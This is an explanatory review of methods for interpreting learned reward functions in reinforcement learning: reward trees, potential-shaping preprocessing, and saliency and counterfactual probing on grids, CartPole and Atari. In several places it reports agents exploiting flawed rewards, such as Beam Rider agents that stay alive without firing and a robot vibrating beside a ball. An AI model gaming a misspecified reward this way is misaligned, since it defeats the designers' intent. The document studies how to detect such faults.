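The tree had only two inputs, so Kalra and Brown could show everything a split does in one heatmap, with position on one axis, angle on the other and colour for the probability of taking the left branch. The heatmaps showed that the tree gave a reward of 1 for small pole angles but had no boundary for keeping the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

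They then trained policies on the tree, on a neural network fitted to the same labels, and on the true reward. In one set of runs the cart started near the centre, as in the training data. In the other it started between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, at the edge of the permitted range. The scores are average true returns over ten training runs, out of a maximum of 200.

| Reward used in training | Starts near the centre | Starts at the edge |
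|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The policies trained on the tree did about as well from normal starts as those trained on the true reward. From the edge, they still balanced the pole but didn't keep the cart in range. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program, because running the agent in its usual conditions doesn't reveal the problem.

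The table doesn't show that the tree is a better reward than the network. The network's lower score near the centre comes partly from three of its ten runs, in which the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned. The network's higher score at the edge comes from a few unusual runs, and the average of the middle half of its results is only 8.8.

The tree's size may also have contributed to the fault. Each split draws one straight boundary across the plane of position and angle, and the true reward needs four boundaries, two for each quantity. With three splits, and only two on any path, the tree could not have represented the full rule even with perfect data. The network didn't have this limit and failed in the same way, which supports Kalra and Brown's explanation that the labels caused the fault. But a reader who notices a missing rule can't tell from the tree alone whether to collect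 more labels or add more splits.

Kalra and Brown say that the tree revealed the fault before any policy training, whereas the network's fault appeared only afterwards. This comparison slightly overstates the tree's advantage. A heatmap of the network's reward against its two inputs, position and angle, would probably have revealed the same fault. The tree's advantage should be greater when the input is too large to plot.

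### Reading handwritten digits

The next environments are grids in which every square shows a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The true reward for a square is the value of its digit. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and the reward model learns the digits' values from preferences between trajectories, without any digit labels.

Kalra and Brown built three versions. The simplest had a 5 by 5 grid of 0s and 1s and a tree with one split. The second had a 5 by 5 grid of digits from 0 to 3 and a tree with three splits, and the third had a 10 by 10 grid of all ten digits and a tree with 15 splits. The table gives the return of policies trained on each reward as a percentage of the best possible return.

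| Reward used in training | Digits 0–1 | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation leaves, soft output | 99.98 | 98.06 | 97.3 |
| Interpolation leaves, hard output | 100 | 95.27 | 92.9 |
| Multi-class leaves, soft output | 92.37 | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Multi-class leaves, hard output | 82.27 | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Neural network | 98.2 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Random policy | 7.38 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

With interpolation leaves and soft outputs, the trees were within 2 percentage points of the network in every version, and slightly ahead of it for 0s and 1s. Multi-class leaves did much worse. In the 0–3 version, every multi-class leaf's most probable reward was 0 or 3, so no leaf stood for a 1 or a 2. A multi-class leaf can give those rewards, so the problem was in the training. Kalra and Brown tried to fix it with several kinds of regularisation, including a penalty on uneven splits, but the penalty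 made the splits harder to read.

To show what a split does with an image, they start with a blank image, switch each pixel on and off in turn, and record how much the probability of going left changes. For a split without a convolution, the resulting heatmap is close to a complete description, because the change caused by each pixel depends on its weight, so the heatmap is in effect a picture of all 784 weights. With a convolution, a pixel's effect can depend on its neighbours, so changing pixels one at a time may miss part of the rule.

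In the 0–3 tree with interpolation leaves, the first split sent 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right, mainly because of pixels in the lower middle of the image. The left split separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1 and the curves of the 2. The right split separated 0s from 3s by the left side of the 0 and the point in the middle of the 3. Each of the four leaves held one digit, with a reward close to its true value. A tree that Kalra and Brown trained directly on the digits' labels was no easier to read.

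This is the paper's best result for readability, because the tree separated the individual digits even though the labels only compared whole trajectories. The grouping is not unique, though. When Kalra and Brown added a convolution to the splits, the first split put 1s with 3s and 0s with 2s, and the tree was about as readable as before. Neither grouping follows the digits' values, so the upper splits show how the tree sorts shapes, and a reader has to look at the leaves to see what it rewards.

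Kalra and Brown also use a "synthetic trace", a set of states sorted by their probability of going left at a given split. A reader compares the two ends to guess what the split responds to. In the 0–3 tree, the traces agree with the heatmaps and show digits with a vertical stroke going one way and many of those with round shapes going the other.

The tree trained on all ten digits was much harder to interpret. The traces suggest that the first split separates upright shapes from curved ones, but people write digits in different ways, so 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s appear on both sides. Kalra and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly how this tree sorts its inputs. Using the hard output instead of the soft one also lost more accuracy than it had with digits 0 to 3. On new pairs of trajectories, the soft output predicted 90.8% of preferences correctly and the hard output 81.8%, compared with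 92.4% for the network. For digits 0 to 3, the soft and hard outputs had scored 96.5% and 94.1%.

### Two Atari games

The last experiments used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The input was a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel video frames, or 28,224 numbers. Kalra and Brown trained trees with three convolutional splits and interpolation leaves between 0 and 1, using preference data that Brown and colleagues released in 2019. They compared the trees with T-REX, the convolutional reward network from that earlier work. Heatmaps had given mixed results on Atari, so they relied on traces and showed only the first and last state of each.

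Some leaves were unreachable. In the Breakout tree, the two lower splits sent every state left, so only the first split affected the reward. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty that pushes each split to send half of the inputs each way on average.

Both Breakout trees rewarded screens with many missing bricks. Players earn points when the ball hits a brick, but there was no sign in the traces that either tree detected these hits. A player who hits bricks soon has fewer on the screen, so hits and missing bricks usually occur together. But an agent that had cleared enough bricks could keep collecting the tree's reward by keeping the ball in play, without hitting any more.

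The Beam Rider fault was more serious. One split gave a reward of 1 to states in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to states in which the ship had just been hit. A hit makes the screen flash yellow, but so does losing a life, and Kalra and Brown think the tree confused the two. They found the same fault in the tree trained with the penalty. In several runs, the agents trained on these rewards moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing. Agents trained on T-REX did this too, but nobody could have predicted it by inspecting the T-REX network.

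This is better evidence for the tree than CartPole, because nobody can plot a function of 28,224 inputs. But the diagnosis is still an interpretation of a few example screens. The first and last states in a trace are the ones a split routes with the most confidence, so they show little about the states in between, where the split could depend on something else. Kalra and Brown could have tested their explanation by adding or removing the yellow flash and checking whether the reward changed, but they don't report doing so.

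For each reward, they trained ten policies for ten million steps each. The table gives the average game score, followed by the average of the middle half of the results, which is less sensitive to a few very good or bad runs.

| Reward used in training | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 / 12.8 | 237.2 / 94.9 |
| Tree, hard output | 50.0 / 16.6 | 189.4 / 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 83.5 / 29.3 | 39.9 / 30.2 |
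| Tree with penalty, hard output | 51.5 / 15.0 | 107.6 / 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 / 48.9 | 323.1 / 254.9 |

The best tree for Breakout had a higher average than T-REX, but only because of a few very good runs. In the middle half of the results, T-REX was well ahead in both Breakout and Beam Rider. The penalty for uneven splits helped in Breakout but hurt in Beam Rider when the output was soft.

### Soft outputs for training, hard outputs for reading

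Kalra and Brown conclude that there is a trade-off between helping the agent learn and making the reward easy to interpret. A soft reward helps the agent learn because it rises gradually as the agent gets closer to a good state, but it mixes all the leaves. A hard reward comes from one leaf, so a reader can trace it to a few decisions, but it may be too sparse. In the one-split example, states with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both have a hard reward of 1, so an agent has no reason to move from the first to the second.

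The evidence for this is only suggestive. In CartPole from normal starts, the hard output did at least as well as the soft one. In the grids with interpolation leaves, the two were almost equal for 0s and 1s, and the hard output lowered return by 2.8 and 4.4 percentage points in the larger versions. With multi-class leaves, it lowered return by about 10 points for 0s and 1s but not at all in the larger versions. In each Atari game, the tree with the best score used the soft output, but across the four direct comparisons, the soft output did better in only two by the average score and three by the middle half of the results. Scores also varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance.

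If the agent trains on the soft tree's output while the reader studies the hard tree, the reader sees only an approximation of the agent's actual reward. Bewley and colleagues chose trees to avoid this problem.

One possible remedy is to use the hard tree during training as well. Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, a method for learning policies, calculates its outputs with hard splits and uses the soft version only for the gradients. Doing the same for a reward would fit the hard tree itself to the labels, but it wouldn't make the reward less sparse.

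### Whether a split that mixes many features is readable

Bewley and colleagues said they rejected soft trees because splits that mix many features are hard to read. In the aircraft tasks, a split could use a weighted sum of distance, roll, g-force and 27 other quantities in different units, and few engineers could say what it means. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) makes the same criticism, but notes that a split on two features can still be drawn.

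Kalra and Brown reply that single-feature splits don't scale to images. One pixel is little help in identifying a digit, since the same digit can be taller, thinner or slightly to one side. The objection is also weaker for images, because pixels have a natural arrangement. A list of 784 weights is unreadable, but the same weights displayed as a picture can show the outline of a 2. Weights for 30 flight measurements can't be displayed this way. So Bewley and colleagues are probably right about measurements, and Kalra and Brown about small images. In Atari, though, each split is itself a small neural network, which the reader has to study through examples, much like a larger network. The tree helps there mainly by limiting the number of decisions to three.

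The choice between gradient descent and single-feature splits is less strict than it was. In 2022 Bewley and colleagues wrote that training a single-feature reward tree end to end was computationally intractable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes GradTree, a method that trains single-feature trees by gradient descent, and extends it to policies. A reward tree trained this way could combine the readable tests of the aircraft trees with a single training loss, though it would still need meaningful features.

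Most recent work on gradient-trained trees in reinforcement learning has likewise been about policies rather than rewards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains a soft tree, then keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each split. This makes the tree easy to read, but it discards about half of the rule if two features had almost equal weights. The bridge study instead keeps all the weights and replaces the sigmoid with a yes/no test, so the splits still mix features. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) tries to concentrate the weights on fewer features during training, but leaves to future work whether people understand the resulting trees faster.

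*DT-PBO* (2025) learns readable trees directly from pairwise comparisons, to help a decision-maker find the option they like best. It chooses splits with a special rule rather than gradient descent.

For images, *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead uses models that process both pictures and text, so that people don't have to choose features by hand. A reward tree built this way could test the distance between the ball and the paddle in Breakout rather than a weighted sum of pixels. The test would be easy to read, but the reader would have to trust the model that measured the distance.

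## The case for simplifying a reward network before drawing it

Reward trees are little help to someone who already has a trained reward network, or who needs one because no readable tree fits the labels well enough. For these cases, Jenner and Gleave propose keeping the network, searching all the rewards equivalent to it for the most readable one, and drawing that. They call this reward preprocessing.

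Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the best policy, so a network may have learned the right goal in a form that nobody would recognise. Earlier attempts to interpret rewards used general machine learning tools to explain all of the network's output, including the part that has no effect on the best policy. Removing that part first should leave less to explain. The result is still a reward function, so a reader can then use the general tools on it.

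### Searching for the simplest equivalent

The search needs a definition of "equivalent", written ~, and a cost J that is low when a reward is easy to read. The simplified reward r′ is then the cheapest reward equivalent to the original r:

r′ = arg min J(r̂), over all r̂ ~ r

Jenner and Gleave treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. A second neural network, with weights θ, computes a potential Φ for each state, and gradient descent adjusts θ to minimise a loss on the shaped reward, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

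In the small grids described below, a table with one number per square replaces this second network. The original reward doesn't change during the search, so the method only needs to evaluate it on given steps. The reward could be a network, a tree or a program with no derivatives, and could come from any kind of human feedback.

A second network can help explain the reward network even though it is unreadable too, because any potential gives an equivalent reward. If the potential network is badly trained, the picture is messier but still shows a reward equivalent to the original.

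In tasks that end, this holds only if terminal states have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent can either wait for a reward of 0 or finish for a reward of 1, with a discount of 0.9. If the terminal state had a potential of −2 and the waiting state a potential of 0, finishing would earn 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent would do better to wait forever.

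Simplifying a reward by hand is riskier because it can change which policy is best. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) warns that this often happens when designers give non-zero rewards only to a few important states.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged, but Jenner and Gleave leave it out because their plots work for rewards of any size. Including it would also have made the search useless, because under the penalties they use, the equivalent reward with the lowest penalty would always be the original multiplied by a number close to zero.

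### What makes a reward easy to read

Jenner and Gleave don't think one formula can capture readability. They suggest using several cost functions, each describing one way a reward can be simple, and letting the user choose among the results.

A sparse reward is easy to read because most steps earn nothing and the reader can concentrate on the rest. Counting the non-zero rewards doesn't work with gradient descent, and a noisy learned reward is rarely equivalent to an exactly sparse one. Jenner and Gleave therefore use the average size of the reward:

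J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s′))]

Here E is the average over a chosen set of steps, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The logarithm favours putting the reward in fewer places. Two rewards of 1 and a single reward of 2 both total 2 under |x|, but they total 1.39 and 1.10 under the logarithm.

The other cost favours smooth rewards, which a reader can follow as a trend over time. It compares each step's reward with the next:

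J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))]

The two costs can rank the same rewards differently. In the three-square corridor from the first section, the direct route earned 0 and 1 under the original reward and 1.1 and 2 under the shaped one. With absolute values, shaping raises the sparsity cost of this route from 0.5 to 1.55 but lowers its smoothness cost from 1 to 0.9. A potential of −1 for the first square and 0 for the others lowers the smoothness cost to 0, because both steps then earn 1. A plot of that reward along the direct route is a flat line, which is simple but doesn't show where the goal is.

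### The simplest reward depends on which steps count

The sparsity cost has a similar weakness, as a small example (not one of Jenner and Gleave's) shows. In state A, an agent can either stay there for a reward of 0 or move to a terminal goal for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. Giving A a potential of 1 changes the reward for staying to 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the reward for reaching the goal to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

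| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | −0.1 |
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Cost if both steps have equal weight | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cost if waiting has a weight of 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

With equal weights, the waiting penalty has a lower absolute-value cost than the original. The original has the lower cost once the weight on waiting exceeds about 0.91, as it does when waiting makes up 95% of the data. No other potential has a lower cost than both at any weight.

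Each version has one zero and one non-zero reward, so they are equally sparse by a plain count. Under equal weights, the waiting penalty has the lower sparsity cost only because 0.1 is smaller than 1. It is arguably harder to understand, since it shows which move is wrong but not what the agent is trying to reach. The potential of 1 is also the best return obtainable from A, so this is the kind of shaping that turns a reward into a list of right and wrong moves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes rewards shaped this way as dense and less interpretable, yet minimizing the sparsity cost selects one here.

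If the data come from an expert who always goes straight to the goal, waiting has no weight and the shaped version has a cost of zero. The picture then shows a reward of zero at every step. The same can happen in a larger task if every action has a certain outcome. If each state's potential equals the return the expert will still collect from there, every step the expert takes earns zero, whatever the original reward was. Preprocessing therefore needs data that include bad behaviour, or a potential too simple to cancel the whole reward.

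Squaring the rewards instead of taking their absolute values would at least rule out ties. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that exactly one equivalent reward is smallest under any given weighted squared measure, but that this isn't true of every measure of size. In the example, with a weight of 0.95 on waiting, the smallest reward by the squared measure is −0.084 for waiting and 0.16 for reaching the goal. But this reward mixes the two readable versions and has no zeros.

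### Results on grids and a mountain car

Jenner and Gleave first tested their method on grids of 10 by 10 squares, which are small enough to draw the reward for every possible step. They gave all steps equal weight. In the first task, the reward was 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. They disguised it with three potentials: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. Preprocessing turned all three back into something close to the original. In the second task, the reward favoured a particular diagonal path to the goal and so wasn't sparse, but the method still recovered something similar because the disguised versions scored even worse on the measure it minimises. The choice between absolute values and logarithms made very little difference.

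This was an easy test, since the method removes exactly the kind of change that Jenner and Gleave had added. But it shows that the search works and that its cost functions favour rewards that look simple to a person.

Learned rewards were much harder to make readable. Jenner and Gleave trained some with the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, using an oracle for the labels. They trained others with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. After preprocessing, the goal tended to stand out a little more in the rewards learned from preferences, but they were still very noisy and hard to understand. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

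The last task was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible steps, too many to draw. Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during five episodes driven by an expert policy. They trained one reward network on labels that followed the true reward. For a second network, they first shaped the true reward with the best return obtainable from each state, to imitate people who give credit for progress. Preprocessing simplified both networks' curves, especially the second's, but left some noise in both. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

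Jenner and Gleave made all these judgements by looking at their own pictures, and they knew the true reward. Someone checking a real learned reward wouldn't have that advantage.

### What leftover noise reveals

The noise that remains is useful information, because shaping can remove only certain differences. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare shaping to a force such as gravity. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the start and finish, but not on the route. Similarly, shaping changes the returns of two routes by the same amount if they have the same start, end and number of steps.

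For example, an agent in a grid can reach the square diagonally up and to the right by going up and then right, or right and then up. Suppose neither route has any true reward, but the learned reward gives 0.2 and 0.1 for the two steps of the first route and nothing for the second. With a discount of 0.9, the first route's discounted return is 0.29 higher. No choice of potentials can change this difference, so it must appear somewhere in the simplified picture. A grid of 100 squares has only 100 potentials to adjust but up to 500 steps, so shaping can't cancel independent errors on all of them.

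If a good search still leaves noise, the learned reward is not just a complicated version of a simple one. Jenner and Gleave draw this conclusion about both kinds of reward they learned on the grids. For mountain car, they also tested the method by shaping the true reward in three ways and preprocessing each version. They got the true reward back exactly, apart from a constant shift, for the two simplest shapings, and got something much simpler than the shaped version for the third. Since the method could remove shaping when there was nothing else to remove, they conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards is probably real error.

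The conclusion is more secure for the grids than for mountain car. In mountain car, Jenner and Gleave calculated the cost on the same kind of expert data that they plotted. A flexible enough potential could have flattened such a curve completely, including its errors, as in the example with state A. The noise may have remained partly because their potential networks were small.

Leftover noise also doesn't show how much the errors matter. If the learned reward gives −0.3 instead of 0 for a move that was already a mistake, the picture looks noisier but the best policy may be the same. A reader who sees noise knows that the reward is wrong somewhere, but still has to check whether the error would change what an agent does.

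### An exact equivalent or an approximate copy

Another way to read a reward network is to fit a simpler model to it and read that instead. Jenner and Gleave describe *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (Russell and Santos, 2019) as an example. It fits one simple model to the whole reward to estimate each feature's importance. It also uses LIME, a general tool that fits a simple model around a single input.

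A small decision tree could serve as the simple model. Unlike a reward tree learned from labels, this surrogate would only imitate the network, and the agent would still train on the network. Its advantage over preprocessing is that it produces rules a person can read. Preprocessing produces another function that somebody still has to draw, which is hard when a state has dozens of variables.

A surrogate only approximates the network, so it can hide the fault the reader is looking for. Such faults can be serious. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells the well-known story of a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

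Suppose that scoring a goal is worth 1, each touch of the ball is worth 0.01 and the discount is 0.99. A tree that ignores touches is off by only 0.01 on the steps where they occur, which would hardly affect its measured accuracy. But touching the ball at every step forever has a return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, while a goal scored 50 steps from now is worth only 0.61. Someone reading the tree would expect the agent to score, when it would actually stay by the ball. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task.

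Preprocessing can move this fault but not remove it. To reduce the reward for each touch to zero, the state next to the ball needs a potential of 1. If the other states have a potential of zero, arriving next to the ball gives a reward of 0.99 and leaving it gives a reward of −1. This replaces the small repeated bonus with one large reward for reaching the ball, which is probably easier to notice.

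A fault can also escape preprocessing if it lies in a part of the reward that isn't plotted. A plot of a grid can include every step, but the mountain car plots show only what an expert does, and an agent in training will try many other things. The simplified reward is still exactly equivalent on those other steps, but a reader of the plots won't see a fault there. The two methods can also work together, since a simplified reward may be easier for a small tree to imitate. Jenner and Gleave present preprocessing as a step before other tools rather than a replacement for them.

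### Whether the equivalence is too wide or too narrow

Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that potential shaping may be too broad a definition of equivalence, because equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to learn from. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates of how good each state is and corrects them through experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports a proof that shaping the reward here has the same effect as starting the table at the potential Φ. Learning is therefore easier when Φ gives the agent good initial estimates than when it gives the agent bad ones.

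One of the disguised rewards in the grid uses minus the distance to the goal as its potential, so the agent gets an immediate bonus for each step closer. Another uses the distance itself, so the agent gets a penalty for each step closer and may head the wrong way at first. Preprocessing makes both look like the same simple goal, so the picture shows what a perfectly trained agent would do, but not whether training will succeed.

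Jenner and Gleave think this mainly concerns trained practitioners, because other people struggle to judge how shaping affects learning. But someone without that training might see a tidy picture of the goal and assume the agent will reach it. Drawing the potential as well would help, since it shows what the search removed.

The definition can also be too narrow, because some applications can tolerate larger changes to the reward. For example, reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that a person crossing a wet floor slips half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome and a reward of 2 for slipping and 0 for crossing safely both average 1, so they rank all policies the same way, even though the second favors slipping. If someone dries the floor and the chance of slipping falls to 10%, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and the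 two rewards are no longer equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution and show that a redistributed reward can have any average in a new environment wherever the probabilities of the outcomes differ. They also describe a wider class of changes, which includes every change that keeps the best actions best, however much it alters the others.

| Change to the reward | Keeps the best policies | Keeps the ranking of all policies | Safe if outcome probabilities change |
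|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribution among outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any change that keeps the best actions best | Yes | Not always | Not always |

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem from earlier work showing that, for a fixed environment, the first three rows list every change that preserves the ranking of all policies. This strengthens the argument about leftover noise. If each action has only one possible outcome, redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible steps. In that case, a learned reward that isn't a shaped or rescaled copy of the true one must rank at least two policies differently, though both may be bad.

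The right definition of equivalence also depends on how the agent chooses. Some models of behaviour assume that the agent picks better actions more often, but not always. Skalse and colleagues proved in their invariance paper that shaping and redistribution leave such an agent's behaviour unchanged. Scaling up the reward does change it, because larger differences make the agent pick the better actions more often. Jenner and Gleave keep the original scale, so their simplified reward is equivalent for this kind of agent too.

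Jenner and Gleave suggest that a wider definition of equivalent rewards might remove more of the noise, at the risk of changing the best policy in other environments. But the widest definition would defeat the purpose of the method, because it allows a reward of 0 for every best action and −0.01 for every other action. Moving −0.01 closer to zero makes the sparsity cost arbitrarily low. The picture would then show only the best policy, and drawing it would require solving the task first.

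Knowing which steps are impossible, such as an agent in a grid jumping to a distant square, doesn't necessarily help either. Jenner and colleagues proved that even then, shaping is the only thing a designer can add to any reward and be sure of keeping the best policies. This holds provided that, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could have separate actions for reaching them. A wider definition therefore usually requires knowing something about how likely the outcomes are, and the guarantee is lost if those probabilities change.

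### Later work

Saulières lists preprocessing among the methods that turn dense rewards into sparse ones while preserving the best policies. There is little sign that anyone has applied preprocessing to larger reward models since 2022, so the main evidence for it still comes from the grids and mountain car.

Later research instead uses a standard equivalent reward to measure how far apart two rewards are. *Calculus on MDPs* gives a rule for picking exactly one reward from each group of rewards that differ only by shaping. Skalse and colleagues do something similar in *STARC*, but also allow for redistribution and differences of scale before measuring the distance. A distance is useful only if there is a second reward to compare, whereas Jenner and Gleave designed preprocessing for people who have a learned reward and no true one to check it against.

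## The case for probing the network as it is

A simplified copy of a reward network, like the one Russell and Santos fitted, can hide faults, so Michaud and colleagues study the trained network directly. They believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to a reward function.

Michaud and colleagues gave their networks an easier task than most reward learning involves. The networks learned to reproduce the true reward for each step taken by an expert policy, rather than to infer rewards from human judgements. The faults they found therefore can't be due to noisy labels.

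### Maps to suggest a guess, altered inputs to test it

Gradient saliency measures how quickly the reward R changes when one input value xᵢ changes:

saliency of xᵢ = |∂R / ∂xᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.03, the pixel's saliency is about 3. Saliency is quick to compute for every pixel at once, but it only describes the effect of very small changes. If the reward has levelled off at 1, every pixel of the goal may have a saliency near zero, even though erasing the whole goal would change the reward.

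An occlusion map makes larger changes, by blurring one region at a time and recording how much the output moves. The method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who used it on policies. They blend the original image I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The mask M is highest at the chosen point and fades with distance, so the blur affects only the area around that point. For a network whose output V is a single number, the saliency of the point is

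½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

If blurring the ball lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, the ball has a saliency of 0.08, which is half the square of the change. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether the ball raised or lowered the output.

Greydanus and colleagues prefer blurring a region to covering it with a grey square, because the network may respond to the square's edges and colour. They also found gradient maps hard to interpret, since a gradient can point towards changes that no realistic image would contain. But plain background looks the same after blurring, so an occlusion map made this way will tend to miss it when the network responds to the absence of something.

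Michaud and colleagues use gradients where each pixel has its own meaning, as in their grids, and blurring where the relevant objects cover many pixels, as in Atari games. They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

Either kind of map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them. To investigate that, Michaud and colleagues make counterfactual inputs by hand, each to test a particular guess. These inputs may show situations that would never occur naturally. Making them takes longer than making a map, so Michaud and colleagues use maps to come up with guesses and counterfactual inputs to check them.

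### A reward for seeing no goal

The first reward network they examined came from the grid described in the first section, where the goal is in one of two corners. The network received two images, the state s before a step and the state s′ after it. The environment's own code gives a reward of 1 if the agent in s′ covers a goal that was visible in s, and 0 otherwise. The code uses s because the agent hides the goal when standing on it.

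The gradient maps showed high saliency for pixels in s′ and very little for pixels in s, so the network couldn't have been following the environment's rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if none is. The two rules always give the same output in training, because there is only one goal and it disappears exactly when the agent reaches it.

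They then made steps on which the two rules disagree.

| Altered step | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Large negative number |

The first two results match the guess, but the third shows that the guess needed correcting, because a network that only checked whether a goal was visible would output 0 for any number of visible goals. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the network gives negative reward for visible goals, rather than positive reward when none is visible.

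This is causal confusion in a very small network task. The saliency map alone would not have established it, because high saliency in s′ is also compatible with many rules that the altered steps ruled out, including one based on the agent being in a corner.

### The score display in Seaquest

For Atari games, the input was a stack of the four latest frames, and the true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball. This makes sense, because the ball can score only when it is close to the bricks, and probably will if it is also moving towards them. In Seaquest, the maps highlighted the score display most consistently.

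In Seaquest the score display updates in the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward from whether those pixels have changed between frames, without recognising the digits or anything else in the game. Breakout also has a score display, but it updates one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

Michaud and colleagues checked this by removing the score from the screen and running the same reward networks again. The Breakout network still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. They recommend hiding the score whenever reward learning is tested on Atari, because real tasks rarely display the reward.

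The Breakout result is less complete. Removing the score confirmed that the network didn't need it, but Michaud and colleagues don't report moving the ball or reversing its direction, so their account of how the network uses the ball is only a plausible reading of the saliency maps.

### Why a large change in output may not matter

The most serious objection to this approach comes from Michaud and colleagues' own results. They tested the grid network in a second environment, with goals in both corners, where its output was wrong on nearly every step. It gave about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal, and slightly less than 0 for other steps. Yet policies trained on this reward got almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct reward.

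This is probably because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. When the agent covers one of the two goals, only one stays visible, so the network's output rises. An agent that maximizes this output therefore still heads for a corner.

Seaquest gave a similar result. Michaud and colleagues trained policies for ten million steps on the true rewards and on the learned ones, with and without the score display. The reward networks had all learned from screens that showed the score.

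| Game and display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score removed the feature that the Seaquest reward depended on most, but the return of policies trained on that reward fell by only 24%. In Breakout, where the reward's output hadn't changed, the return fell by 37%. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the score display, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. The true reward doesn't depend on what is on the screen, so some of the losses must have another cause, such as the policies' own use of the score or chance differences between runs. Michaud and colleagues give no range for these figures, so small differences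 between them mean little, but the figures clearly don't follow the pattern suggested by the maps and the noisy output.

Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. But rescaling or potential shaping can change the output enormously without changing the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it only slightly but give the agent a different goal. They suggest that better methods could start from EPIC, a measure of the distance between two rewards that accounts for rescaling and potential shaping.

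Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative, meaning that they flag major differences along with many irrelevant ones. But they warn that the methods can miss faults and could give engineers a false sense of security. Checking a false alarm takes some time, but if the methods miss a fault, engineers may use the faulty reward function in training.

The good results in the two-goal grid could also be misleading. Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid with an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. With no goals visible, the learned reward would be about 1 on every later step, so the agent would head straight for the object and earn a true return of zero. Training an agent in the two-goal grid would not reveal this problem, but giving the reward network an altered input with no goal reveals it immediately. The reader still has to realise that such an object might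 exist.

### Untested readings of saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps on policies, before anyone had applied them to rewards. In a set of 90 papers, it found 11 that made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

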